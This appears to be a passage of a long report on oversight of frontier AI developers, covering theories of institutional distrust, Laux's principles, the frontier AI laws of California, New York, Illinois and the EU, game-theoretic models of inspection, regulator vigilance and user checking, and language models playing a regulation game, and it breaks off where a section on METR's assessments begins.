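The older writers said less about the harm distrust does. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1998) began his chapter in *Trust and Governance* with the common experience that distrust damages personal relations and workplaces. Trust is also risky, because more trust makes betrayal more likely. Braithwaite proposed building distrust deeply into institutions so that people could safely trust each other in daily life. One of his examples was the jury, where using twelve citizens instead of one guards against the chance that some are corruptible, without anyone having to accuse a particular juror.

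A developer could build distrust into its safety testing by having a second team repeat every important test. The teams could talk frankly because neither would have to vouch for the other. This benefit depends on the rule covering everyone, because managers who ordered a repeat of only one researcher's work would be accusing that researcher.

In *Speaking Softly and Carrying Big Sticks*, Braithwaite observed that the separation of powers had been central to thinking about public institutions but not private ones, because people saw the autocratic state as the threat to freedom. That thinking leaves out private frontier AI developers. A developer's chief executive may control the release date, the safety team's budget and what the board hears about both. The company could divide those powers without waiting for a regulator, although the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman suggests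 that a formal division may not limit a chief executive's power in practice.

The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka described a similar effect in whole countries and called it the paradox of democracy. Elections, fixed terms of office and independent courts are all based on the assumption that rulers might abuse their power. These safeguards make trust less risky for citizens, so a culture of trust can grow. In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, Sztompka (1997) added that the effect should be strongest when people use the safeguards sparingly and only after significant breaches of trust.

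Annual audits of every developer seem to conflict with that advice, but less so if it is punishment that should be used sparingly. A yearly audit that usually ends in a short list of repairs can become as routine as a lift inspection, while a yearly lawsuit could not. Sztompka was also asking what makes people trusting, whereas a regulator that wants to find dangerous flaws might reasonably accept a little less trust to find more of them.

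The historical evidence does not fit the paradox neatly. In *Worrying about trust*, Sztompka wrote that trust in rulers and their institutions had been declining while democracy spread across the world, and called this a puzzle. This may be because citizens of democracies learn more about their rulers' failings. If so, stricter oversight of AI could make developers more trustworthy but less trusted, because audits would expose their mistakes.

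### Laux's six principles

The legal scholar Johann Laux turned this tradition into principles for AI. His article concerns the people who oversee AI systems, such as a doctor who reviews a system's treatment advice or an auditor who examines its decisions afterwards. He wrote it mainly with public bodies in mind, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Laux argued that overseers may lack skill, since people sometimes defer too much or too little to a machine. They may also have bad incentives, as when an auditor goes easy on a client to win repeat business.

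Applying the principles to developers goes beyond what Laux wrote. They apply easily to outside auditors and regulators, who do the corrective work he describes, but less easily to a developer's own managers, who build and sell the system.

Laux's principle of justification requires whoever sets up oversight to show that it works, preferably with experiments. Periodical mandates limit how long an overseer holds the job, so that auditors rotate before they grow too close to a client. Collective decisions assign a judgement to several people. Laux thinks two are usually too few to improve on each other's judgement, and he warns that groups can become polarised or amplify their members' errors.

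He uses "limited competence of institutions" to mean limited legal powers, not limited skill. No oversight body should hold all the powers, and several bodies with comparable expertise should be able to check one another. Justiciability and accountability mean that people can challenge a decision through a court or an appeal, and that negligent overseers may be liable. Transparency means that the public can see how the oversight works, in terms laypeople can understand, and whether a human is really involved.

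Laux expects these principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their skill. Rotation may even reduce skill, because a new auditor has to learn how the client's systems work. That loss could be large in frontier AI, where few people outside the companies have the relevant experience.

Collective decisions need several people who are independent of each other. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20% chance of keeping quiet about a bad finding. If they decide independently and any one of them may speak out, the chance that all three keep quiet is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three depend on the same client for their next contract, they may well keep quiet together, and the chance could be close to 20%.

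### What current laws require

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, while smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties.

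The large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards and their internal governance. They must review it every year and publish changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Every three months they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and they may not lie about such risks. The framework must also cover the security of model weights, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

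New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold as California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Developers there must retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, a requirement that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues single out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They must also report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

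The EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the European market, with added duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Most of the resulting documents go to the European Commission's AI Office and not to the public. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and asks for outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

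| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | All providers, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Must publish | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report on each new model | Summary of training data |
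| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on these risks | General state employment law | Protection and confidential channels | EU whistleblower directive |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 | No |
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

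Maximum fines differ widely. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, and New York's amended RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation. The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million. Whether these fines change a developer's behaviour depends on how likely it is to be caught and what it gains by breaking the rule.

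Madison hoped that each person's private interest could help guard public rights, and whistleblower protection is the part of these laws that comes closest to that idea. California's SB 53 protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about a danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). But it mainly covers staff who assess or manage those risks, so an engineer on an unrelated product who noticed a problem might not qualify. Illinois also requires confidential reporting channels (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). SB 53 reduces the penalty for speaking up but adds no reward, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays some people who report financial fraud a share of the resulting fines.

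The next table sets Laux's principles against the four laws.

| Principle | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Written framework | Written framework | Written framework and audit | Risk assessment for the AI Office |
| Periodical mandates | **Not served** | **Not served** | Yearly audit, which does not by itself rotate auditors | **Not served** |
| Collective decisions | **Not served** | **Not served** | **Not served** | Expert panel can warn but not decide |
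| Limited powers | One body receives reports, another enforces | Separate oversight office and attorney general | Auditor, emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office holds most powers |
| Justiciability and accountability | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general receives incident reports | Fines, which the EU's top court can review |
| Transparency | Framework public, incident reports confidential | Framework public | Framework public | Most documents go to the regulator |

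No law yet requires a panel to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. The EU's panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a risk, but the office decides what to do. The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain results, but only for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Limits on how long an overseer can serve are nearly as rare. For example, a requirement for annual audits does not in itself stop a developer from hiring the same firm for twenty years.

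The laws only partly satisfy Laux's principle of justification, because a framework states what the developer intends to do, while the principle calls for evidence that it works. Accountability to the public is also weak in California, where only the attorney general can seek the penalty. A citizen who believes that a published framework is false can complain but cannot sue to enforce the law.

### Checkers who depend on the developer

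In Madison's design, the branches of government can restrain one another. Congress can deny a president funding, and a president can veto a bill. An outside assessor has no comparable power over a frontier AI developer and usually needs the developer's permission to see anything important. A regulator that relies on incident reports also depends on the developer for information.

Sometimes the checker also depends on the developer for money. Under the Illinois law, the developer retains its own auditor, and a firm that wrote a harsh report could lose the client. By Madison's test of pay, the auditor's independence would be "merely nominal". That is probably too severe, because an auditor has a professional reputation to protect and the law includes rules on auditors' access and reporting, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, so a developer cannot lawfully grant or refuse access as it pleases.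 The financial pressure remains, and it would be strongest for a small firm with one or two large clients.

Lawmakers could reduce the pressure on auditors by having developers pay them through a common fund and having the regulator assign each developer an auditor for a single five-year term. The developer could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding, and the auditor would have no renewal to seek. Madison's argument about judges' tenure and Laux's argument for rotation both support this, and five years is long enough to learn how a company works. The system would be hard to run if only three or four firms had the skill to do the audits, especially if some of them also sold advice to developers.

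Rival developers come closer to Madison's model than auditors do, because they have the expertise to find a competitor's mistakes and a motive to publicise them. But they also have a motive to exaggerate, and giving them access to a competitor's records would expose its trade secrets. Their interests also coincide on some questions, because no developer gains by showing that its own model shares a rival's weakness or that the whole industry needs stricter rules.

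An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. The Illinois audits check compliance, in large part with a framework that the developer wrote itself. A company could pass easily with a vague framework and fail with a demanding one, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

The EU has a related problem with what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, explain that private standards bodies turn the Act's general requirements into technical rules. The law presumes that companies following those rules comply with the Act. Large companies have the staff to take part in this work and tend to dominate it, while civil society groups often attend only as observers. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto the resulting standards.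 Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance. These arrangements do not govern general-purpose models, but they show how an industry can shape oversight before inspections begin.

### Who checks the auditor and the regulator

If auditors check developers, somebody has to check the auditors. In *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, Brennan (2000) connects the question "who shall guard the guardians?" to Hume's maxim. A designer who assumes that every official may be a knave has to assume the same of the inspectors. Another layer of inspectors only moves the problem up a level, while costing money and creating new opportunities for abuse.

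One answer to the question of who guards the guardians is that the community does. Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, argues that reputation keeps institutions honest, and discusses communities with rules about when people may harvest or use a mountain. This works only if neighbours can see whether the guardians do their job. Hardly anyone can see whether an auditor looked hard enough for dangerous behaviour in an AI model. A careless audit may produce the same clean report as a careful one, and if the model happens to be safe, the carelessness might never be discovered.

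Financial auditing offers a partial solution. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand the job to another partner after five years. An AI regulator could likewise repeat a random sample of audits, or plant a known flaw in a test model and see which auditors find it. A planted flaw would test auditors' skill even when the models they normally examine are safe.

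The regulator also needs oversight. Courts can overturn its decisions and legislators can question its officials, but both usually act only on problems they know about. O'Neill, in a lecture that the University of Cambridge reproduces, said there is "no complete answer" to the question of who guards the guardians, because every guarantee ultimately depends on trusting somebody. Lawmakers can still choose whom the public must trust, and avoid making every check depend on people with the same interest.

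California's secrecy rules make it hard for the public to monitor its regulator. SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*) exempts critical incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. There are good reasons for this, since such reports may contain trade secrets or describe unrepaired weaknesses. But a journalist cannot request a report to find out whether officials acted on it. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but the summary will not name the companies or reveal how the office handled any particular case. If officials ignored an employee's serious warning, that employee might be the only person outside the office in a position to object, and SB 53 protects disclosures to regulators and employers but not to the press.

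## How checking changes a developer's incentives

Regulators and auditors will never see most of a developer's safety decisions, so their checks have to work mainly by changing what the developer expects. A company that thinks an inspector may ask for its test records has a reason to run the tests properly, even in years without an inspection. Game theorists modeled such checks for arms control, pollution and speeding, and researchers have since applied the same logic to AI. Their models explain how the threat of inspection can make a developer safer, and why people tend to stop inspecting once the developer becomes safer.

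### The inspection game

In the simplest model, one developer faces one regulator. The developer saves *c* by skipping a safety measure, such as a round of tests, but pays a penalty *F* if the regulator catches the omission. An inspection costs the regulator *k* and always uncovers an omission. Catching one is worth *v* to the regulator, perhaps in public credit or a bigger budget. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The penalty is larger than the saving, and catching an omission is worth more than an inspection costs.

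| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer leaves out the measure | Developer: *c* − *F*; regulator: *v* − *k* | Developer: *c*; regulator: 0 |
| Developer keeps the measure | Developer: 0; regulator: −*k* | Developer: 0; regulator: 0 |

Neither side can stick to one choice. If the developer always complied, the regulator would save money by never inspecting. The developer would then start leaving out the measure, and the regulator would start inspecting again. In the game's only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), both sides choose at random with particular probabilities.

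Suppose the regulator inspects with probability *q*. Leaving out the measure gains the developer *c* − *qF* on average, while complying gains it nothing. The developer therefore complies if *q* is above *c*/*F*, violates if *q* is below it, and is indifferent when the two are equal. Similarly, if the developer violates with probability *x*, an inspection gains the regulator *xv* − *k* on average, which is zero when *x* equals *k*/*v*. In equilibrium, each side makes the other indifferent:

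inspection rate = *c*/*F*, and violation rate = *k*/*v*.

For example, suppose the omission saves the developer $10 million and the penalty is $40 million. An inspection costs the regulator $1 million, and catching a violation is worth $5 million to it. The regulator then inspects 25% of the time, and the developer violates 20% of the time.

### Why a higher fine may not reduce violations

If a legislature doubles the penalty to $80 million, the equilibrium inspection rate falls to 12.5%, but the violation rate stays at 20%. The higher penalty deters the developer at first, so inspectors find fewer violations. If the violation rate dropped to 10%, an inspection would bring the regulator $500,000 on average and cost it $1 million. The regulator would then inspect less often until violating was as attractive as before.

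*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) credits the game to the political scientist George Tsebelis. He used it to criticise people who treat the chance of detection as fixed, when an inspector adjusts it in response to the behaviour of those being inspected.

According to the formula, halving the cost of an inspection to $500,000 would halve the violation rate to 10%, and so would doubling the value of catching a violation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. The unit may slightly lower the cost of inspections and slightly raise the value of catching violations, because a standing team needs less preparation for each case and its staff will want cases to show for their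 work.

A higher fine also helps if the regulator can commit to inspecting. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leadership" for an inspector announcing a strategy and sticking to it. In the example with a $40 million penalty, a regulator committed to inspecting 26% of the time makes the expected penalty $10.4 million, slightly more than the saving, so the developer always complies. With an $80 million penalty, a 13% inspection rate has the same effect at half the cost. But the commitment is hard to keep, because every inspection of a compliant developer costs $1 million and finds nothing. A legislature can take away the option of skipping inspections by fixing their frequency in law, as Illinois did when it required yearly audits.

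People in laboratory experiments do not behave quite as the theory predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 participants play 30 rounds of a version of the game. Some could steal from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in one condition and 25 in the other. In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Instead, it reduced both, and thefts fell more than inspections. Inspectors in the high-penalty condition checked more often than was rational, which made the penalty effective.

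A more recent experiment suggests that offenders may not notice such vigilance. In *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), some of the 675 participants could take money meant for the German Red Cross, while others chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%. When a participant had deliberately chosen the sanction, higher sanctions went with more monitoring. But the potential takers, who saw the sanction but not the monitoring, expected about the same chance of detection regardless of the sanction. If developers reason similarly, a regulator that raises its fines should also publicise how often it inspects. But a company whose lawyers study the regulator would probably estimate the chance of detection better than people in a one-round experiment.

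### What New York's fine can deter

The paradox applies only if the penalty exceeds what the developer saves by violating. If the penalty is smaller, the developer gains by violating even when it knows an inspector will come, and raising the penalty far enough does change its behaviour. Some developers may be in this position under New York's RAISE Act.

The Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). The fuller text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* covers failing to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with the developer's own safety framework. A developer could therefore be fined for skipping a test promised in its framework, but this provision gives it no reason to promise the test.

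Suppose skipping the test saves $20 million because the model reaches customers three weeks earlier. Even if the state were certain to find out, the developer would pay at most $1 million and keep $19 million. A $1 million fine deters only omissions that save less than $1 million if detection is certain, and only those that save less than $100,000 if the chance of detection is 10%. A company at the Act's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The maximum fines were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original $10 million maximum would have been too low to deter the developer in this example.

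The fine is only part of *F*. A developer with a proven violation may also lose customers, staff and political goodwill. If publicity about the skipped test reduced its profit by $50 million, *F* would be $51 million, and the developer would comply whenever the chance of detection was above about 39%. Nearly all of the deterrence would come from other people's reactions, and the state would contribute mainly by establishing the facts.

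Public distrust can add to *F*. Customers who already have doubts may leave after one proven violation, and legislators may find it easier to pass a stricter law. But only losses that the developer could have avoided by behaving well count towards *F*. People who avoid its products whatever an inspector finds add nothing, because good behaviour would not win them back. Well-grounded distrust responds to evidence, so it deters violations better than cynicism does.

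Reputational losses can also discourage honesty. If reporting an incident cost a developer $50 million in business, and hiding it risked the same loss plus a $1 million fine, the developer would expect to lose less by hiding it unless the chance of discovery was above 98%. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) shows that a regulator who wants companies to report their own failures has to reduce the penalty for early disclosure. Otherwise a company may wait, hoping to fix the problem before the next inspection. Customers would similarly have to penalize a cover-up more than an honest report. If a discovered cover-up cost the developer $200 million in business plus the fine, and an honest report cost $50 million, the developer would expect to lose less by reporting once the chance of discovery exceeded about 25%.

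### Customers who check

In the inspection game, only the regulator checks developers. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who check developers themselves and stop using a system they find unsafe. It defines trust as reduced monitoring, so users who check a developer less count as trusting it more. For Hardin, trust was a judgement about someone's reasons, whereas this definition concerns only behaviour. That makes trust easy to measure, but it counts users who are too busy to check as trusting.

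A user and a developer meet repeatedly. The developer builds either safe systems, at an extra cost, or unsafe ones, which expose it to a penalty. It earns money only when the user adopts its system. The user follows one of five strategies:

- Always adopt, and never check.
- Never adopt.
- Play tit-for-tat: adopt in the first round, check in every round, and afterwards adopt only if the developer was safe in the previous round.
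- Play tit-for-tat until the developer has been safe for several rounds in a row, then adopt without checking most of the time. If an occasional check finds an unsafe system, return to tit-for-tat.
- Play tit-for-tat until the developer has been unsafe for several rounds in a row, then stop adopting and check only occasionally. If a check finds a safe system, return to tit-for-tat.

Suppose adoption is worth 4 to each side, safety reduces the developer's payoff by 1, the penalty for being unsafe is 0.5, and the two meet for 10 rounds. If the user always adopts, a safe developer earns 4 − 1 = 3 per round and an unsafe one earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the developer earns more by cutting corners. A tit-for-tat user stays with a safe developer but leaves an unsafe one after the first round. The safe developer still earns 3 per round, while the unsafe one earns 3.5 only once, an average of 0.35 per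 round.

The next table adds the users' payoffs, on the assumption that each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.1 and using an unsafe system lowers it by 0.8 per round. Users following the last two strategies switch after three rounds and then check a quarter of the time. All figures are averages per round.

| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
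|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −0.8 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.9 | −0.18 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Trust after three safe rounds | 3.95 | −0.18 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Distrust after three unsafe rounds | 3.9 | −0.13 | 3 | 0.35 |

A minority of users who check can protect everyone else. If a share *s* of users play tit-for-tat and the rest always adopt, an unsafe developer earns 3.5 − 3.15*s* on average, which is less than a safe developer's 3 once *s* exceeds about 16%. A developer with many customers therefore has a reason to be safe even if five out of six never check, as long as it cannot identify the users who do and sell a safer product to only those users.

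### How vigilance decays

The same table shows why that minority may disappear. Once developers are safe, a user who checks every round earns 3.9 and one who never checks earns 4, because both get the same safe product but checking lowers the first user's payoff. As users notice this and copy those who earn more, the share who check falls below 16%, and developers again gain by cutting corners.

Whether users start checking again depends on how much each check reduces their payoff. If a check reduces it by 0.1, a tit-for-tat user facing an unsafe developer loses 0.18 per round, while one who always adopts loses 0.8, so checking becomes attractive. If a check reduced it by 1, the tit-for-tat user would lose 1.08 and do worse than the one who always adopts. Both would do better to stop using AI.

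Bashir and colleagues found three simple states in which a large population could settle. In the first, nobody adopts AI and developers build unsafe systems. This state is stable if unsafe AI harms its users, and a penalty cannot change that, because a developer without customers has no reason to spend money on safety. In the second, everyone adopts unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe AI benefits its users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, everyone adopts safe AI, which is stable only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

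The penalty has to be that large because users in the third state have stopped checking and no longer threaten to leave, so only the penalty restrains the developer. In the worked example, the penalty of 0.5 is half the cost of safety, so universal trust would not last. A penalty of 1.5 would reduce the unsafe developer's earnings from trusting users to 2.5, so the developer would stay safe even if nobody checked. In the model, the developer pays this penalty whenever a user adopts an unsafe system, regardless of who detected the problem. If the authorities caught only half of all violations, the actual fine would have to be more than twice the cost of safety.

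The cost of checking influences which state a population reaches. Bashir and colleagues simulated a population that began with equal numbers using each strategy. Safety cost developers 0.5, and the penalty was only 0.1. When the checking cost was low, developers soon became safe, and the most common users were those who become distrustful after repeated unsafe rounds. These users gave developers the incentive to be safe that the weak penalty did not. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

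Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which 100 simulated users and 100 simulated developers learned from their own results. Developers mostly stayed safe even at a checking cost of 1, and unsafe development became widespread only at a cost of 2. The results differed from those under imitation because learners occasionally tried a random strategy, which kept some vigilant users in the population. When learners experimented ten times as often, 56% of developers still chose safety at a cost of 2, but safety collapsed at a cost of 1 when they experimented rarely and revised their views quickly. Random audits might have a similar benefit, because they would continue after most people had lost interest.

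Regulators become less vigilant for the same reason users do. Wagner and Knoepfle give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. In the early 2000s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed them largely on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing lost more than $20 billion, about 20,000 times New York's maximum fine for a first AI violation. Even a very large *F* evidently does not guarantee care, perhaps because managers under competitive pressure underestimate the chance of having to pay it.

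Wagner and Knoepfle argue that concern for its reputation can keep a regulator vigilant. In their model, a company that notices a missed inspection concludes that the regulator has given up and stops making an effort, so the regulator keeps inspecting to prevent this. Inspections should then follow a schedule, because a company can tell when a scheduled inspection is missed but not when a random one is. Random inspections are cheaper if the regulator can commit to them, for example by having one office plan the inspections and another carry them out, with records that the public can verify.

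The argument for scheduled visits depends on neglect leaving traces. It applies well to the security of model weights, because a company can't rebuild a neglected system in the week before an inspection. It applies less well to a rushed safety test, which may leave little evidence unless the developer has to keep records that nobody can rewrite later.

Ishikawa and Fontanari found similar cycles in the inspection game when large groups of citizens and inspectors copied their more successful peers. Inspectors inspected less when violations were rare, violations then rose, and inspections increased again. The violation rate averaged over a full cycle was *k*/*v*, regardless of the penalty. In smaller groups, chance could end the cycle permanently. Their simulations of 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors usually ended with no violators if the penalty was either very high or barely above the gain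 from violating, but this outcome was less likely with penalties in between.

When inspectors were extremely scarce, the outcome depended on the initial level of violations and not on the penalty. If violations began below *k*/*v*, inspectors gave up first and every citizen eventually became a violator. This mechanism is relevant to a new AI regulator, which may lose its budget during a quiet early period because it has found little. The specific numbers carry over less well, because there are only a few frontier developers and they do not simply copy one another.

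### Regulators with a record to protect

Bashir and colleagues treated the regulator as a fixed penalty. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, made it a third player with its own interests. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. In most of the simulations, adoption was worth 4 to each of the three. Following the rules reduced the developer's payoff by 0.5, and an enforcing regulator reduced an unsafe developer's payoff by 1.5. Enforcement reduced the regulator's own payoff by either 0.5 or 5, and punishing an offender reduced it by another 0.5.

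In the basic version, regulators never gain by enforcing. When users adopt a system, a lax regulator earns 4 whether or not the system is safe. An enforcing regulator earns 3.5 if the system is safe and 3 if it is unsafe, because punishing the developer lowers its payoff further. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop investing in safety. Harsher punishment does not help, because regulators do not impose it.

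Alalawi and colleagues first tried rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. This could produce some safe development, but often in cycles. Regulators enforced the rules to earn the reward, developers complied, and regulators stopped enforcing because they had nobody left to catch. Like the regulator's payoff in the inspection game, a bonus for each violation found disappears when enforcement succeeds.

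In the next version of the model, users can see the regulator's record and adopt AI only if it was good. A lax regulator now earns nothing, because nobody adopts, while one that enforces the rules on a safe developer earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so regulators have a reason to keep enforcing even when they find no violations. In simulations with 100 members in each group, this conditional trust led to safe development and full adoption when enforcement cost 0.5. The result held whether or not unsafe AI harmed users, and whatever the reward for catching offenders.

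At an enforcement cost of 5, the solution failed. A regulator that enforced the rules on a safe developer would earn 4 − 5 = −1, so it did better by being lax and earning nothing. If unsafe AI harmed its users, neither safety nor adoption emerged. If it still benefited them somewhat, conditional trust reduced adoption, because users turned down systems they would have used. Distrust of a weak regulator may therefore deprive people of useful products without improving the regulator, unless somebody also pays for its staff and computers.

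One questionable assumption is that the regulator receives funding only when users adopt AI, as it might from a tax on AI sales. Under this assumption, public distrust directly threatens the regulator's budget. A regulator funded from general taxation would feel this pressure only if voters complained to their representatives. Funding tied to sales could also make a real regulator reluctant to announce that a popular product was dangerous.

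Users also need to know the regulator's record. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments help users identify which systems have been effectively regulated, and that evaluators register their tests in advance. California's confidentiality rules for incident reports make it harder for users to judge how well regulation is working.

### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the same game. In each game, three copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the user, the developer and the regulator without communicating. The payoffs matched those of Alalawi and colleagues, including enforcement costs of 0.5 and 5. An unsafe system gave users either a fifth of the normal benefit or a small loss.

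In single-round games, letting users condition their trust on the regulator's reputation had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o's users mostly refused to adopt AI in the ordinary game, but with conditional trust all three players became more cooperative, even at the high enforcement cost. Mistral Large's players generally chose trust, safety and enforcement in the ordinary game. With conditional trust, its users refused to adopt AI, its developers were unsafe and its regulators were lax, even when the enforcement cost was low.

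In ten-round games, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first, but less as the rounds went on, while trust among the users it played stayed low throughout. When Mistral Large played these roles, trust and cooperation dipped at first and then recovered. Repetition therefore led to something like declining vigilance with GPT-4o but not with Mistral Large.

The results also changed when the researchers gave one player a personality, such as that of a strict regulator or a risk-averse user. Without personalities, GPT-4o had cooperated in the game where trust was conditional, enforcement was cheap and unsafe AI was harmful. When one player had a personality in the same game, both models mostly returned to the outcome in which users did not adopt AI, developers were unsafe and regulators were lax.

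If one added sentence about a player's character can reverse the outcome, the experiment gives little guidance about how actual regulators or customers would behave. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model strongly affects the results, and suggest that the models may be mixing the payoffs with attitudes to regulation from their training data. The experiment is more informative about the risk of asking a language model to help design AI policy, since two models gave contradictory answers to the same question. It also doesn't independently support the other two AI papers, because Paolo Bova and The Anh Han worked on all three.

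### Where the models fit AI badly

Customers in these models can pay to check whether a developer is safe. That assumption is reasonable for the quality of a coding assistant's work, but not for the security of model weights, which an outside assessor has to check. An outside assessment could be cheap for each customer because thousands can read the same report, but it only works if the report is reliable and customers act on it.

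The models also assume that the person who uses an unsafe system suffers the consequences. Consider a chatbot that serves its subscribers well but also helps a criminal attack a hospital. Suppose a subscriber gets 90% of the normal benefit, or 3.6 per round in the earlier example. A tit-for-tat user who left after the first round would average only 0.36 per round, before subtracting the cost of any checks. Each subscriber would have to give up most of the product's value to protect strangers, and few would. This leads to the second of Bashir and colleagues' long-run states, in which everyone adopts unsafe AI, and only a penalty above the cost of safety removes it. Public distrust therefore has to reduce harm to bystanders mainly through voters, courts and regulators.

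Developers in the model of Bashir and colleagues are also simpler than real ones, because each is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. None behaves safely for three rounds to earn its users' trust and then cuts corners, although that is the obvious way to exploit users who check less after a good record. If users then checked only a quarter of the time, a given user would take four rounds on average to notice. A developer might also follow this pattern without planning to, if it took good care with its early models and competition later made the same care seem too expensive.

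The simulations usually involve 100 developers who copy whoever earns most, but there are only a few frontier developers. These large companies can study the regulator, lobby for lower fines or move some of their work abroad, and none of the models includes these responses. Having so few developers also makes inspection easier. If there were five developers and a thorough inspection cost $5 million, a government could inspect all of them every year for $25 million. It would not need to inspect at random, and if the law required the inspections, regulators could not quietly stop when they found nothing. The models also leave out resentment, although experiments suggest that people sometimes make less effort when someone controls them.

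The last difference is in how much users can learn from results. A tit-for-tat user leaves after one bad round, which is a good rule if a bad round means a wrong answer or a leaked file, but useless if the first bad round is a catastrophe. A clean record also reveals little about the risk of rare disasters. If an unsafe practice had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in each round, a developer that followed it would still have a 90% chance of a clean record after 100 rounds. Users who judged by results would conclude that the practice was safe and stop checking. To prevent a first catastrophe, somebody has to examine the practice itself, for example by finding out which tests the developer ran and what its monitoring failed to catch.

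## What outside assessors have found at frontier developers

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR examined the safety arguments, tests and monitoring systems of several frontier developers, always with their permission. In some assessments it read a single document, and in others it worked for weeks with a company's code and staff. Most of the assessments concerned Anthropic, so the record is fullest for a company that chose to allow outside assessment.

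### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

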